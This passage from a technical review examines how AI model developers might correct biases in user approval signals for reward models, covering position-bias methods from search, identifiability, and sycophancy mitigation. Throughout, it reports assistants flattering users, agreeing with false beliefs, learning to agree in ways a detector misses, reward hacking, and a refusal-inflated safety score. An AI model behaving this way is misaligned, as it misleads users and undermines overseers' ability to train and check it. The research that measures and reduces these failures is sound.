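In the second row, affine correction was worse than no correction. Its score stayed at 0.337 even when the researchers gave it the true values of a and b, so bad estimates can't be the reason. They attribute the result to the very low examination probabilities and call for ways to reduce the variance. The mixture-based method was also faster, taking 110 seconds while affine correction took at least three and a half hours.

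The method needs the same result to appear many times for the same query, and about 15 times was enough in these simulations. Assistants usually write a new reply for each user, so a developer could use the method only on standard answers that many people see. Flattery would also narrow the gap between the clusters. In the worked example, users approve of plain replies 18% of the time when they are right and 2% when they are wrong, so showing each reply about 40 times would separate the two groups fairly well. Flattery raises those rates to 28.5% and 18%, and each reply would then have to be shown about 250 times.

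Even two clear clusters might not correspond to right and wrong answers. For example, if people react more when a chat is ending, the higher cluster could consist of farewells.

### Which features each method can handle

The dividing line is whether a feature changes how many people pass judgment or what judgment they pass.

| Feature | IPS | Affine correction |
|---|---|---|
| Task, such as looking up a fact or chatting | Works if the developer knows the reaction rates | Works, but adds nothing |
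| Farewells that attract hearts | Works if people are only readier to react | Works |
| Left-hand position in an interrupted chat | Probably works | Works, but adds little |
| Confident wording | May come close | Works if a and b are accurate |
| Length, lists and citations | Can't fully correct | Works if a and b are accurate |
| A mistake near the end of a long reply | Can make matters worse | Works if a and b allow for the position of the mistake |
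| Siding with the user | Fails | Works only while users still favor right replies |
| A mistake that users can't detect | Fails | Fails |

IPS could correct for the extra hearts that farewells receive. If messages containing "bye" drew twice the usual share of hearts at Meta only because people tend to react as they leave, IPS would count each of those hearts as half, and training with the reward model would not push the assistant to say goodbye.

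Propensity weighting can amplify false approvals when a mistake comes late in a response. If only a third of readers reach the last paragraph, a developer might treat this as an examination problem, use one third as the propensity, and triple the weight of each approval. But many of those approvals come from people who never saw the mistake, so the weighting would triple the weight of their false approvals too.

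To correct for flattery, the developer has to subtract the approval it adds, which requires knowing how often users approve wrong answers that flatter them. The developer can't estimate that rate from clicks and heart reactions alone. Someone has to check whether a sample of the replies is correct, or vary the replies' style while keeping their content the same.

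## Can the effect of style be separated from the effect of content?

Affine correction needs users' approval rates for right and wrong replies in each style. A developer would like to estimate these from the ordinary log by fitting a model with one part for style and another for content, as search companies do with rank and relevance. This works only if the model is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would leave just one possible value for each parameter. Otherwise, several sets of values fit equally well, and more data of the same kind won't help the developer choose between them.

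### The two-tower model

YouTube, Airbnb and Yandex have all used two-tower models to correct for bias in user feedback. One neural network, the relevance tower, scores a page from its content. Another, the bias tower, scores the circumstances in which the user saw it, such as its rank. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, analyse the most common version, which adds the two scores:

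P(click) = σ(uₖ + v)

Here uₖ is the score for rank k, v is the page's relevance score, and σ again turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The company trains both towers together to predict clicks, then ranks pages by v alone.

Suppose page A always appears at rank 1, where users click it 50% of the time, and page B always appears at rank 2, where they click it 27% of the time. The page and rank scores must then add up to 0 for A and −1 for B. The pages may be equally good and rank 2 may lower the sum by a point, or rank may make no difference and page B may be a point worse. Both explanations fit the clicks perfectly. If the pages shown at a rank never appear at any other, one can add any constant to that rank's score and subtract it from those pages' scores without changing any predicted click rate.

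Moving a page to another rank shows whether rank or the page itself is responsible for the gap. If users click page B 50% of the time when the engine shows it first, rank explains the gap, but if they still click it 27% of the time, the page is worse. Not every page has to move, but the moves have to link all the ranks, directly or through other ranks. One constant always remains undetermined, because adding 1 to every u and subtracting 1 from every v leaves their sums unchanged. This constant doesn't affect the order of the pages, so the developer can set u₁ to 0.

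Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, gives an example in which the links are incomplete. An engine shows four pages in two different orders, with these click rates:

| | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order | A, 90% | B, 64% | C, 40% | D, 5% |
| Second order | B, 80% | A, 72% | D, 20% | C, 10% |

Under the position-based model, if everyone looks at rank 1, A must have a relevance of 0.9 and B a relevance of 0.8. But C's relevance could be 0.4 if everyone looks at rank 3, or 1 if only 40% of people do, so C may be the third-best page or the best. The log doesn't contain enough information to compare the top two pages with the bottom two, because no page ever moved between those two pairs of ranks.

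Ranks can also be linked without exact swaps. Most two-tower models calculate a page's relevance score, v, from its features, and Hager and colleagues prove that two ranks are linked if pages with nearly the same features appear at both and v changes smoothly with the features. If two near-identical pages get 50% of clicks at rank 1 and 27% at rank 2, the model can't give them very different relevance scores, so it has to attribute the gap to rank. If x₁ and x₂ are the pages' features and L is the steepest rate at which v can change, the arbitrary constants for the two ranks can differ by at most 2L times the distance between x₁ and x₂. The model is then approximately identifiable, and the approximation improves as the pages become more alike.

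The theorem is harder to use than it sounds. With many features, few pages are close to each other, and a deep network can give quite different scores even to pages that are close.

### How the old system distorts the new one

Hager and colleagues tried to explain why two-tower models trained on clicks from good ranking systems ranked pages worse than models trained on clicks from poor ones. The ranking system in use when the clicks were collected, called the logging policy, decides where each page appears. If it always shows each page in the same position, the model may be unidentifiable, meaning that different parameter values fit the clicks equally well. This alone doesn't explain the result, because a model is either identifiable or not, while the models' rankings got gradually worse as the logging policy improved.

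They prove that the logging policy makes no difference to an identifiable model that can reproduce users' true click probabilities. A model that can't do this makes errors, and the policy determines how much each error counts. Suppose the old system put recent pages at the top, users like recent pages, and the new model has no access to dates. The new model will attribute some of the clicks on recent pages to their rank.

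To test this, they took about 31,500 queries from Bing, with 136 features for each page, and simulated a million search sessions at a time. When the model matched the simulated users, it recovered the true effect of rank from features alone, even if the order of the pages never changed. A model with a separate relevance score for each pair of query and page failed when the order never changed, but succeeded once some sessions had a random order. When the model didn't match the users, for example because it had only 100 of the 136 features, its estimates were wrong, and they got worse as the order became less random. An old system that put the best pages at the bottom distorted the estimates just as much, so the errors came from the uneven placement and not the quality of the ranking.

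As long as there was some randomness, weighting each example by one over the probability that its page appeared at that rank removed the old system's contribution, but not the model's own errors.

For an assistant, the logging policy is the version that wrote the replies. If that version mostly praised people who shared something personal, and those people give more hearts whether or not they are praised, a model that predicts hearts without accounting for the type of conversation will overestimate the effect of praise.

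### Style is part of the reply

In search, the relevance tower never receives the rank, whereas a reward model gets style and content from the same text.

That makes identification much harder. Suppose that a reply's approval rate is θ · γ, where θ is the chance that the user is willing to react and γ is the chance that the reply satisfies them. Both may depend on anything in the prompt and the reply. Now take any positive function h of the same text:

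(θ · h) · (γ / h) = θ · γ

So θ · h and γ / h fit the log exactly as well as θ and γ, as long as both stay between 0 and 1. If users approve a plain reply and a flattering one 12% of the time each, all of these explanations fit:

| Explanation | Plain reply (θ × γ) | Flattering reply (θ × γ) |
|---|---|---|
| The plain reply is better | 0.2 × 0.6 | 0.4 × 0.3 |
| They are equally good | 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.3 × 0.4 |
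| The flattering reply is better | 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.2 × 0.6 |

Any method, including ImplicitRM, which Wang and colleagues built on this equation, needs an assumption from outside the log to choose between them. For example, the developer could assume that θ depends only on the type of task. Replies to the same type of task would then share a θ, so the developer could compare their approval rates directly. But this assumes that flattery doesn't affect who reacts. Allowing for false approvals makes the problem worse, because the model then has three unknown functions and still only one approval rate.

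*Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) illustrates the same difficulty with the example of how politeness affects how quickly an email gets a reply. A fair comparison would be between polite and rude emails that are otherwise alike. But an email's words determine its tone, so once a researcher adjusts for all of the words, the probability that the email is polite is either 0 or 1, and there is no matching email with the opposite tone to compare it with.

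They adjust for two predictions of the outcome instead of the whole text. They train a network to make both predictions from the text, one as if the email were polite and one as if it were rude. They then compare polite and rude emails for which both predictions are similar. This works if the content that affects the outcome does not fully determine the tone, if readers perceive the tone the writer intended, and if the text contains everything that affects both the tone and the outcome.

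Chat logs could easily break these conditions. If an assistant praises every business plan, the log contains no unpraised plans for comparison. If cheerful users get warmer replies and also give more hearts, their mood affects both and may not show in the text. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) encounters both problems with reward models. It finds overlap important but hard to control in practice, and its experiments could adjust for users' differing aims only because the researchers assumed they knew those aims.

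Search engines have trouble even with features that lie outside the page. In *Whole Page Unbiased Learning to Rank*, Mao, Zou and colleagues (2024) point out that clicks depend not only on a result's position but also on its height on the screen and whether it includes a video. On real data, methods that corrected only for position had done no better than training on raw clicks. Mao and colleagues therefore use an algorithm to infer from the click log how these features, relevance and clicks affect one another. But the algorithm has to start from the relevance scores of a biased model.

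### Showing the same content in two styles

Researchers can measure the effect of style by showing the same content in two styles and randomly choosing which one each user sees, much as they can measure the effect of position by moving a page in the search results. The search experiments with bold type did exactly this, because bolding text doesn't change its words. An assistant's developer could similarly vary how fast text appears or, in voice mode, how expressive the voice sounds.

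Measuring the effect of a style that lies in the wording, such as flattery, requires rewriting the replies. The developer would have a language model write a plain and a flattering version of each reply, show one of them at random, and record the reaction. Both versions would then go to the same mix of users, and they would be correct equally often if the rewriting didn't change the content. Any difference in approval would then come from the style.

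The experiment can give more than an average difference. In the affine formula, the approval rate of either version is a · γ + b, with the same γ for both. Eliminating γ gives a straight line:

flattering rate = m · (plain rate) + c

where m is the flattering style's a divided by the plain style's a, and c is the flattering style's b minus m times the plain style's b. Take the invented values from the earlier example, and suppose the assistant is right on 80% of one group of requests and 30% of another, though the developer doesn't know this. Users approve the plain versions 14.8% and 6.8% of the time, and the flattering versions 26.4% and 21.15%. The line through these two points has m = 0.656 and c = 0.167.

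The developer can now convert any flattering reply's approval rate into the rate the same content would have received in a plain style. In the example, the flattering reply's 22.2% converts to 8.4%, which is below the plain reply's 13.2%. The better reply therefore ranks higher, without anyone having to check an answer.

Even with perfect rewriting, this works only if users react to each style the same way in both groups, which they probably wouldn't if one group was factual questions and the other was small talk. The plain style is also only a reference point, like setting u₁ to 0, so the conversion removes the advantage of flattery but keeps every mistake users make about plain replies, such as approving the advice to take iron with tea.

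The experiment would also have to be large. The developer would need roughly 13,000 flattering replies in each group to measure the gap between 26.4% and 21.15% to within about a tenth of its size. If users reacted a hundredth as often, the developer would need about 1.7 million in each group. The largest companies could collect that many, since Meta had at least a million prompts for each version in its experiment with hearts.

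The assumption that approval rises in a straight line with a reply's quality may also be wrong. It holds if every reply is either right or wrong, but approval of a partly right reply might jump once the reply is good enough. IPS and affine correction both convert each click or missing click into a number and average the results. Oosterhuis proves that any such method can guarantee an unbiased estimate only if the chance of a click rises in a straight line with relevance.

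Oosterhuis gives the example of a user who looks at every item and picks one with a probability equal to its share of the total relevance. If the other items' relevances add up to 0.01, an item with a relevance of 0.01 gets picked half the time, and one with a relevance of 0.1 gets picked 91% of the time. People who choose between two replies side by side may behave similarly. He found neither an equally clear limit nor a general guarantee for methods that fit a whole click model, and he suggests that the field replace "unbiased" with "debiased".

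### Rewriting twice

A language model that rewrites a text usually changes more than the instructions ask for. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show how this can mislead measurements of what a reward model responds to. They took film reviews that began with a vowel, misspelled some of the words, and had GPT‑4o rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant. GPT‑4o also corrected the spelling. One review scored −7.6 before the rewrite and −5.6 after it, as if beginning with a vowel had lowered its score by two points.

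Their remedy is to rewrite the rewrite. When GPT‑4o changed the review back to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites have correct spelling, so comparing them with each other gives the right answer, that the first letter makes no difference. For a reply that was flattering to begin with, the estimate is

effect of flattery = score(flattering again) − score(made plain)

and the original drops out. Averaged over many replies, this gives the true effect if two conditions hold. The accidental changes must be equally likely in both directions, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the style. As Reber and colleagues added more misspellings, the double rewrite kept giving an effect near zero, while a single rewrite went further and further wrong.

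On several leading reward models, the effect of length was also much smaller when measured by double rewriting than by directly comparing long and short replies. Much of the apparent preference for length therefore came from other differences between the replies. The length coefficients from Chatbot Arena may partly reflect such differences too, because they come from ordinary replies, not rewritten ones.

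The method is cheap, since rewriting 25,000 reviews twice costs about $60. Reber and colleagues applied it to reward models, but a developer could replace the reward model's score with users' approval rate. Bharadwaj and colleagues did something similar when they had people compare pairs of rewritten replies, although their judges saw both versions at once and hadn't asked the questions themselves.

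### What a rewrite can't hold constant

Removing a hedge changes the claim, since "the pain is muscular" is stronger than "the pain is probably muscular". The experiment can still measure how much the hedge lowers approval, but it can't show that the whole drop is due to presentation bias.

Siding with the user is even harder to separate from content. A rewriter can add "great question" to the reply that tells the shopkeeper the price will be $96, but can't make that reply confirm $100 without changing its content. Replies that agree with a mistake never share their content with replies that correct it, just as the top and bottom ranks in Oosterhuis's example never share a page. Treating undeserved praise as a style doesn't solve the problem. Oosterhuis requires that one can determine how an item is displayed without knowing its relevance, and whether praise is undeserved depends on whether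 the plan is any good. So for the central part of sycophancy, someone has to check the answers.

The number of possible feature combinations is a practical problem. Hager and colleagues give the example of a results page with five positions, three content types and two device types, which makes 30 combinations that the data must link. Ten style features, each either present or absent, make 1,024. A developer could assume that the effects are additive and measure only ten, but if praise works better in a confident reply than in a hesitant one, the model is wrong again and the logging policy can distort it.

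Features of a reply also change together. *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026) compared assistants with different personalities, and the extraverted one wrote 146 words per reply on average, while the conscientious one wrote 90. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied an assistant's warmth and how far it tailored its answers to the user, but couldn't separate the effects of either from those of changes in the answers' length and readability. Double rewriting doesn't solve this, because changes that depend on the direction of the rewrite don't cancel. For example, if making a reply warmer adds twenty words and making it plainer removes them, the difference in length remains.

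Flattering people in order to study flattery may also be unethical, since Cheng and colleagues found that people who read sycophantic replies were less willing to repair a relationship. A more cautious design would rewrite only replies that were already flattering, giving half of the users a plain version and the rest a version with about as much flattery as before. This would measure the effect of flattery only in replies where the assistant already flatters. Reber and colleagues warn that such an effect can differ substantially from the effect of adding the same feature to replies that lack it, so the result might not apply to a future assistant that flatters in other situations.

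Search engines can sometimes estimate position bias without new experiments. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, do this by using cases where successive ranking systems put the same page at different ranks. Comparing successive versions of an assistant doesn't isolate the effect of style in the same way, because each version writes its own replies and the content changes along with the style.

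No published experiment appears to have given users of a live assistant the same reply in randomly chosen styles, though companies may have run such experiments privately. The closest is a 28-day trial in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which assigned people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day by text, with a neutral voice or with an expressive voice. Each person had their own conversations, so the replies differed in content as well as presentation.

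### Recording the uncertainty

Without such experiments, a developer could at least use a model that shows how uncertain its estimates from the log are. Ordinary click models return one value for each parameter, even if many others fit the data. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis, 2026) replaces each value in the position-based model with a probability distribution over its possible values, which should be wide when many values fit the data.

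The new model, which estimates attention as a distribution instead of a single value, was tested on simulated clicks on lists of five results. Its distributions centred near the true values, whereas the usual single-value model underestimated attention to the first three ranks. The new model also predicted clicks better, perhaps because it can start from a vague estimate instead of an arbitrary precise one.

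The widths of the distributions are less trustworthy. In theory, fitting the clicks as closely as possible shrinks each distribution to a single point, even if the data don't justify that certainty. Stopping training early and rewarding the model for uncertainty can prevent this, but Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis acknowledge that there is no objective test of whether the resulting widths are right.

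Their model also treats attention and relevance as independent, which would be a serious weakness in chat. If users approve a reply 12% of the time, θ and γ could be 0.2 and 0.6 or the other way round, but they can't both be 0.6. Separate ranges for θ and γ would allow both to be 0.6, because they don't capture the fact that a high value for one requires a low value for the other. Even rough ranges could help a developer decide which replies to check by hand or show in a second style.

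## How well have corrected reward models done in tests?

Wang and colleagues' ImplicitRM is the most direct attempt so far to apply propensity correction to a reward model. In simulations, it recovered people's ratings from incomplete feedback better than the alternatives did, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether it makes an assistant less sycophantic. Other researchers have tried to make reward models ignore particular features of style, or have penalized agreement itself. Several of them measured sycophancy, though some tested only for a stock phrase.

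### How ImplicitRM interprets silence

ImplicitRM starts from the equation Y = Y\* × T, which means that a user copies a reply only if they are both satisfied with it and disposed to react. These two conditions divide replies into four groups, only one of which results in a copy. For a reply that nobody copied, ImplicitRM calculates the chance that it belongs to each of the other three groups from estimates of p, the chance that the user was satisfied, and t, the chance that the user was disposed to react.

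| Group | Satisfied | Disposed to react | Log | Chance if there is no copy | With p = 0.6 and t = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Copy | 0 | 0% |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | Nothing | (1 − p)t / (1 − pt) | 9% |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | Nothing | p(1 − t) / (1 − pt) | 55% |
| Negative and passive | No | No | Nothing | (1 − p)(1 − t) / (1 − pt) | 36% |

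In the example, an uncopied reply counts as 55% of a positive example and 45% of a negative one. A developer who treated silence as rejection would count it as entirely negative.

Two small networks on top of a frozen language model produce p and t. For each training batch of replies, ImplicitRM first uses the current p and t to calculate the group chances. It then holds those chances fixed while it moves p towards the share of satisfied users and t towards the share disposed to react. Agarwal and colleagues alternated between two similar steps when they estimated trust bias in Gmail.

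Wang and colleagues prove that this training is unbiased if the group chances are already right. Its objective then equals, on average, the one a developer would use if they knew every user's satisfaction. This condition is demanding, because the group chances come from p and t, which training is supposed to find.

The example shows how the method can go wrong. With p at 0.6 and t at 0.2, users should copy 12% of these replies. If they do, the next estimate of satisfaction is 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.545, which is 0.6 again. But a developer who started with p at 0.3 and t at 0.4 would also expect 12%, and the next estimate would be 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.205, which is 0.3 again. Because the same copying rate leaves either estimate unchanged, only the design of the networks and their starting point can favor one over the other, which is the identifiability problem again.

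### Tests on hidden ratings

Wang and colleagues used three collections of rated replies, HelpSteer (rated for helpfulness), UltraFeedback (given overall scores by GPT‑4) and PKU-SafeRLHF (rated for harmfulness). They turned the ratings into yes-or-no labels and hid some of the positive ones to imitate users who don't react. They then compared each reward model's predictions with the full labels. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the labels that a model explains. A perfect model scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

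| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as rejection | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Plain IPS | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Stabilized doubly robust | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| NNPU (assumes that every positive is equally likely to be hidden) | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| SelectMix (built for wrong labels) | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Plain IPS did badly, but this isn't a fair test of IPS in general. The researchers adapted methods designed for explicit ratings by treating unlabeled replies as negative, so a user's silence still counted as rejection. The version Oosterhuis describes for clicks avoids this problem.

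NNPU also accounts for the possibility that a silent user is satisfied. On HelpSteer and UltraFeedback it achieved most of ImplicitRM's gain over the naive method, but on PKU-SafeRLHF less than half. The best competing method on each dataset had an R² only 0.03 to 0.05 below ImplicitRM's. SelectMix had a smaller average error than ImplicitRM on HelpSteer (0.26 against 0.29) and UltraFeedback (0.17 against 0.20).

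Wang and colleagues also tested two versions of ImplicitRM, each without one of its two main parts: the allowance for satisfied users who stay silent, and the separate estimate of each reply's propensity. R² on the three collections fell to 0.24, 0.45 and 0.68 in one version and to 0.22, 0.39 and 0.65 in the other, so both parts help. The paper's table and text differ on which version lacked which part, so it isn't clear which part matters more.

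The correction helped most when feedback was scarce. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM led the naive method by about 0.65 when the log recorded 10% of the satisfying replies, and by about 0.10 when it recorded 90%. Meta's hearts are much scarcer than any feedback in this test, appearing on about one message in a thousand.

The researchers then used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train two small assistants, and had another language model judge the replies to harmful requests. For one of them, Qwen2.5‑7B, these are the shares of replies judged safe:

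| Reward model | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as rejection | 84% | 90% | 77% |
| Best rival | 91% | 94% | 84% |
| ImplicitRM | 93% | 97% | 88% |

The judge counted refusals as safe, and Wang and colleagues did not report how the trained assistants handled ordinary requests. Some of the gain could therefore come from the assistants refusing too much.

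### What the simulation left out

In the simulation, the chance that a user was disposed to react was 0.5 to the power of (1 − Y\*). If Y\* is the yes-or-no label, satisfied users always react and dissatisfied users react half the time, before the random hiding. If Y\* is the original graded rating, better replies draw more reactions. Either way, the chance depends on the user's true preference and not on the task or the reply's length, warmth or confidence. The test therefore omits the situation that motivated the method, where equally satisfied users copy facts but not small talk.

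The simulation also assumed that every positive was sincere. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later work allow for accidents such as misclicks. But misclicks are roughly random, whereas false approval of flattering replies biases the estimate in their favor. In the earlier invented example, the flattering reply still came out ahead after dividing by the true propensities, so ImplicitRM would rank it first even with perfect estimates of t.

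Even a perfect R² would only mean that the reward model had reproduced GPT‑4's ratings. If GPT‑4 gave higher scores to replies that praised the user, the reward model would too.

### Retraining on rewritten replies

ImplicitRM corrects for missing reactions, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues addressed which features a reward model favors. They compared people's choices between their rewritten pairs, which differ mainly in one feature, with those of four reward models trained on the same large preference dataset. On average, the reward models tended to prefer the version with more of the feature (a correlation of +0.36), while people slightly preferred the version with less (−0.12).

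The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of all pairs, and on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness or jargon. Language models that developers use as judges were especially biased toward flattery, choosing the flattering reply about 75–85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

To reduce this disagreement, the researchers took training pairs in which neither reply had the feature and had GPT‑4o add it to the reply people had rejected. They still labeled the other reply as preferred. After further training on these pairs, mixed with ordinary ones, the reward models disagreed with people on 32.5% of the test pairs. Their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

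The average combines very different results. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues call these two increases overcorrection. The original reward models already chose flattering replies less often than people did, and the new training made them choose such replies even less often.

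The increase for flattery is about four pairs in a hundred, so it could be due to chance. It would also be a failure only if the goal is to match people's preferences. A reward model that rejects flattery more often than people do might judge correctness better, but nobody checked which replies were correct.

A deeper limitation is that the new pairs add flattery only to replies that had already lost a comparison. They can therefore train a reward model to penalize flattering language, but not to identify when agreeing with a user is justified.

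### Rewards that ignore a chosen feature

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a reward model to give similar scores to replies with and without a chosen feature by penalizing any difference between the two distributions of scores. In the unconditional version, the penalty compares all replies that have the feature with all replies that lack it. In the conditional version, it compares them separately among the replies that people chose and among those they rejected.

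Comparing good and bad replies separately matters when a feature is correlated with quality. Suppose 80% of replies containing a certain phrase are good, compared with 20% of replies without it. An accurate reward model should give the first group a higher average score, but the unconditional penalty pushes the two averages closer together. The conditional penalty only compares replies of the same quality, so it can remove the credit for the phrase and keep the credit for quality.

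The researchers tested this on sycophancy by adding the phrase "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the chosen replies and 20% of the rejected ones. They then trained an assistant with each reward model and sampled 50 replies to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 replies contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts. The unconditional penalty lowered this to 62.64%, and the conditional penalty lowered it to 19.78%.

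The experiment shows that the penalty can greatly reduce an assistant's overuse of a phrase, but it is a weak test of sycophancy. In the prompt template, the user suggests the correct answer and asks for confirmation, so "Yes, you are right" is true. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the assistant would correct a user who was wrong, and the researchers reported no accuracy figures for this task.

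They did report accuracy when they planted a different false cue in training data for classifying reviews as positive or negative. For restaurant reviews, both penalties raised accuracy considerably. For film reviews that contained the cue, the conditional penalty, which had removed the planted phrase most effectively in the earlier experiment, lowered average accuracy from 74% to 58%, while the unconditional one raised it to 88%.

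A developer who uses this method also has to name the unwanted feature in advance. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes CausalRM, which is meant to remove that requirement. CausalRM divides the model's internal summary of a reply into two parts and calculates the reward from only one. A second network is trained to predict people's choices from the other part, while training also changes the summary to make those predictions fail. Information that predicts the choices should therefore collect in the part that sets the reward, and irrelevant style in the other.

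CausalRM has some of the better evidence on correctness. An assistant trained with it solved 74.0% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 67.8% for one trained with a standard reward model. On unfamiliar problem sets, the figures were 89.6% and 83.1%. CausalRM also chose the better reply more often than the standard model on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions (66.2% against 58.5%).

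Its test of "sycophantic bias" again used a planted phrase, "Sure, here is the response:". This phrase is less relevant than the earlier one because it expresses no opinion about anything the user has said. After training on data in which the phrase appeared mostly in the preferred responses, the standard reward model's accuracy on familiar kinds of dialogue fell by 11.4 points and CausalRM's fell by 1.7.

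CausalRM also keeps whatever best predicts people's choices, which would include flattery if people really do choose flattering replies. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a somewhat closer test, in which the reward model had to avoid favoring replies that were flattering but wrong, but the flattery was again an inserted phrase.

### Removing a direction inside the reward model

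A developer can also correct a reward model after training. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this with five reward models. Inside such a model, a long list of numbers, h, represents each reply. The researchers averaged these lists for long correct answers and for short correct answers to the same questions, and took the difference. That difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that stands for length. They then removed the part of h that lies along it before the model calculated its score:

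h′ = h − (p · h)p

The tests used questions with known answers to separate style from correctness. An older reward model favored long answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. Removing the direction reduced both errors without lowering accuracy on short answers.

The method also worked for hedging. Before the correction, all five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer prefaced with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding that hedge to the right answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it by an average of 22.6%. After the correction, each model preferred the direct wording on questions where it could identify the right answer, and the hedged wording where it couldn't. Unlike raw approval, a reward of this kind could encourage an assistant to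 match its confidence to its knowledge.

The same method did not fix sycophancy, which Fein and colleagues classify as too complex for a single direction to capture. We would expect this if sycophancy depends on how a reply relates to the facts. For example, when the correct price is $96, "You're right" is a good answer to a shopkeeper who says $96 and a bad one to a shopkeeper who says $100.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

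Penalizing length can make an assistant overconfident. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model against a leading reward model, with a penalty for each reply's length:

new reward = old reward − λ × (number of tokens)/100

The experiment used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. The penalty shortened the replies as intended, but the assistant also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open trivia questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused these changes, not the training in general. One possible reason is that hedges make replies longer. With λ at 8, a ten-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.8 points.

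Accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test did not change, so a developer who relied on that test would have seen shorter replies and no harm.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that this blind spot is general. Developers usually check a correction on a fixed collection of replies, often one like the collection they used to fit it, so the targeted bias is almost guaranteed to disappear from the check. But the trained assistant writes new replies that score highly on the corrected reward, and these may exploit a feature that was rare in the collection. A correction that has moved the bias elsewhere or made the replies worse can therefore give the same results on the fixed collection as a successful one, even if the developer knows the true quality of every reply in it.

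The remedy is to have a model optimize the corrected reward and then examine what it writes. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two starting models and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported results to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it elsewhere.

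### Penalizing agreement

Agreement is hard to remove by treating it as a matter of style, so a developer might penalize it directly. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs, but they did not test it. They cite an experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward. The assistant was less sycophantic when it chose whichever of several replies scored highest on this corrected reward.

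A separate penalty for every prompt would take too many resources, so Shapira and colleagues also propose a single penalty for all prompts in which the user is wrong. This keeps agreement from rising on average, but agreement would still rise on questions where the reward strongly favors it and would fall further than necessary on the others.

The penalty depends on a detector that can recognize agreement, and training may teach the assistant to agree in ways the detector misses. For example, the assistant could learn to support a user's false belief by choosing which facts to mention, without saying that the user is right.

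A more basic danger is a detector that flags agreement whether or not the user is mistaken. With the earlier penalty of 0.5, an optimization strength of 4, and a reward that is otherwise equal for agreement and disagreement, an assistant that used to agree with correct users 80% of the time would agree with them only 35% of the time.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose changing the data instead. Suppose a dataset has 900 pairs in which the user is right and people chose the agreeing reply, and 100 in which the user is wrong and people chose the correction. A reward model that can't judge the users' claims would learn that agreement wins 90% of the time. If each of the 100 pairs counted nine times, agreement would win only half the time.

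They did not test giving some pairs more weight either, and it would work only where people chose well. In Chatbot Arena, visitors favored the more agreeable reply especially strongly when the user had made an invalid moral claim, so giving those pairs more weight would make the reward model more sycophantic. The same weights also would not suit every dataset. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreeable replies was 7.8 points for low-stakes claims and 16.3 for high-stakes claims, but in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 for low-stakes claims to 2.9 for high-stakes claims.

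Two other methods either replace human preferences as the source of the reward or add training in reasoning. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) adapts the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule from survey research in which people give an answer and predict what others will say. The model's own outputs supply both, so the method needs neither correct answers nor human ratings. It reduced sycophancy about as much as training on correct answers did. However, the experiments used one dataset, and the reward favors the answers the model already tends to give. If the model answers that a 20% cut followed by a 20% rise restores the original price, this training would preserve the mistake.

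*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that training a model's step-by-step reasoning raised truthful accuracy by between 31.9% and 46.4% over a sycophantic baseline. Without that training, asking models to reason in steps sometimes lowered their accuracy by up to 6.4%.

### The cost of overcorrection

An assistant that never gives in to its users would pass many tests of sycophancy, but it would also ignore good evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, separately measured how four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters responded to pressure and to evidence. When a model's first answer was right, a simulated user suggested a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" When the first answer was wrong, the user supplied a note with evidence for the right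 one. A good assistant should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

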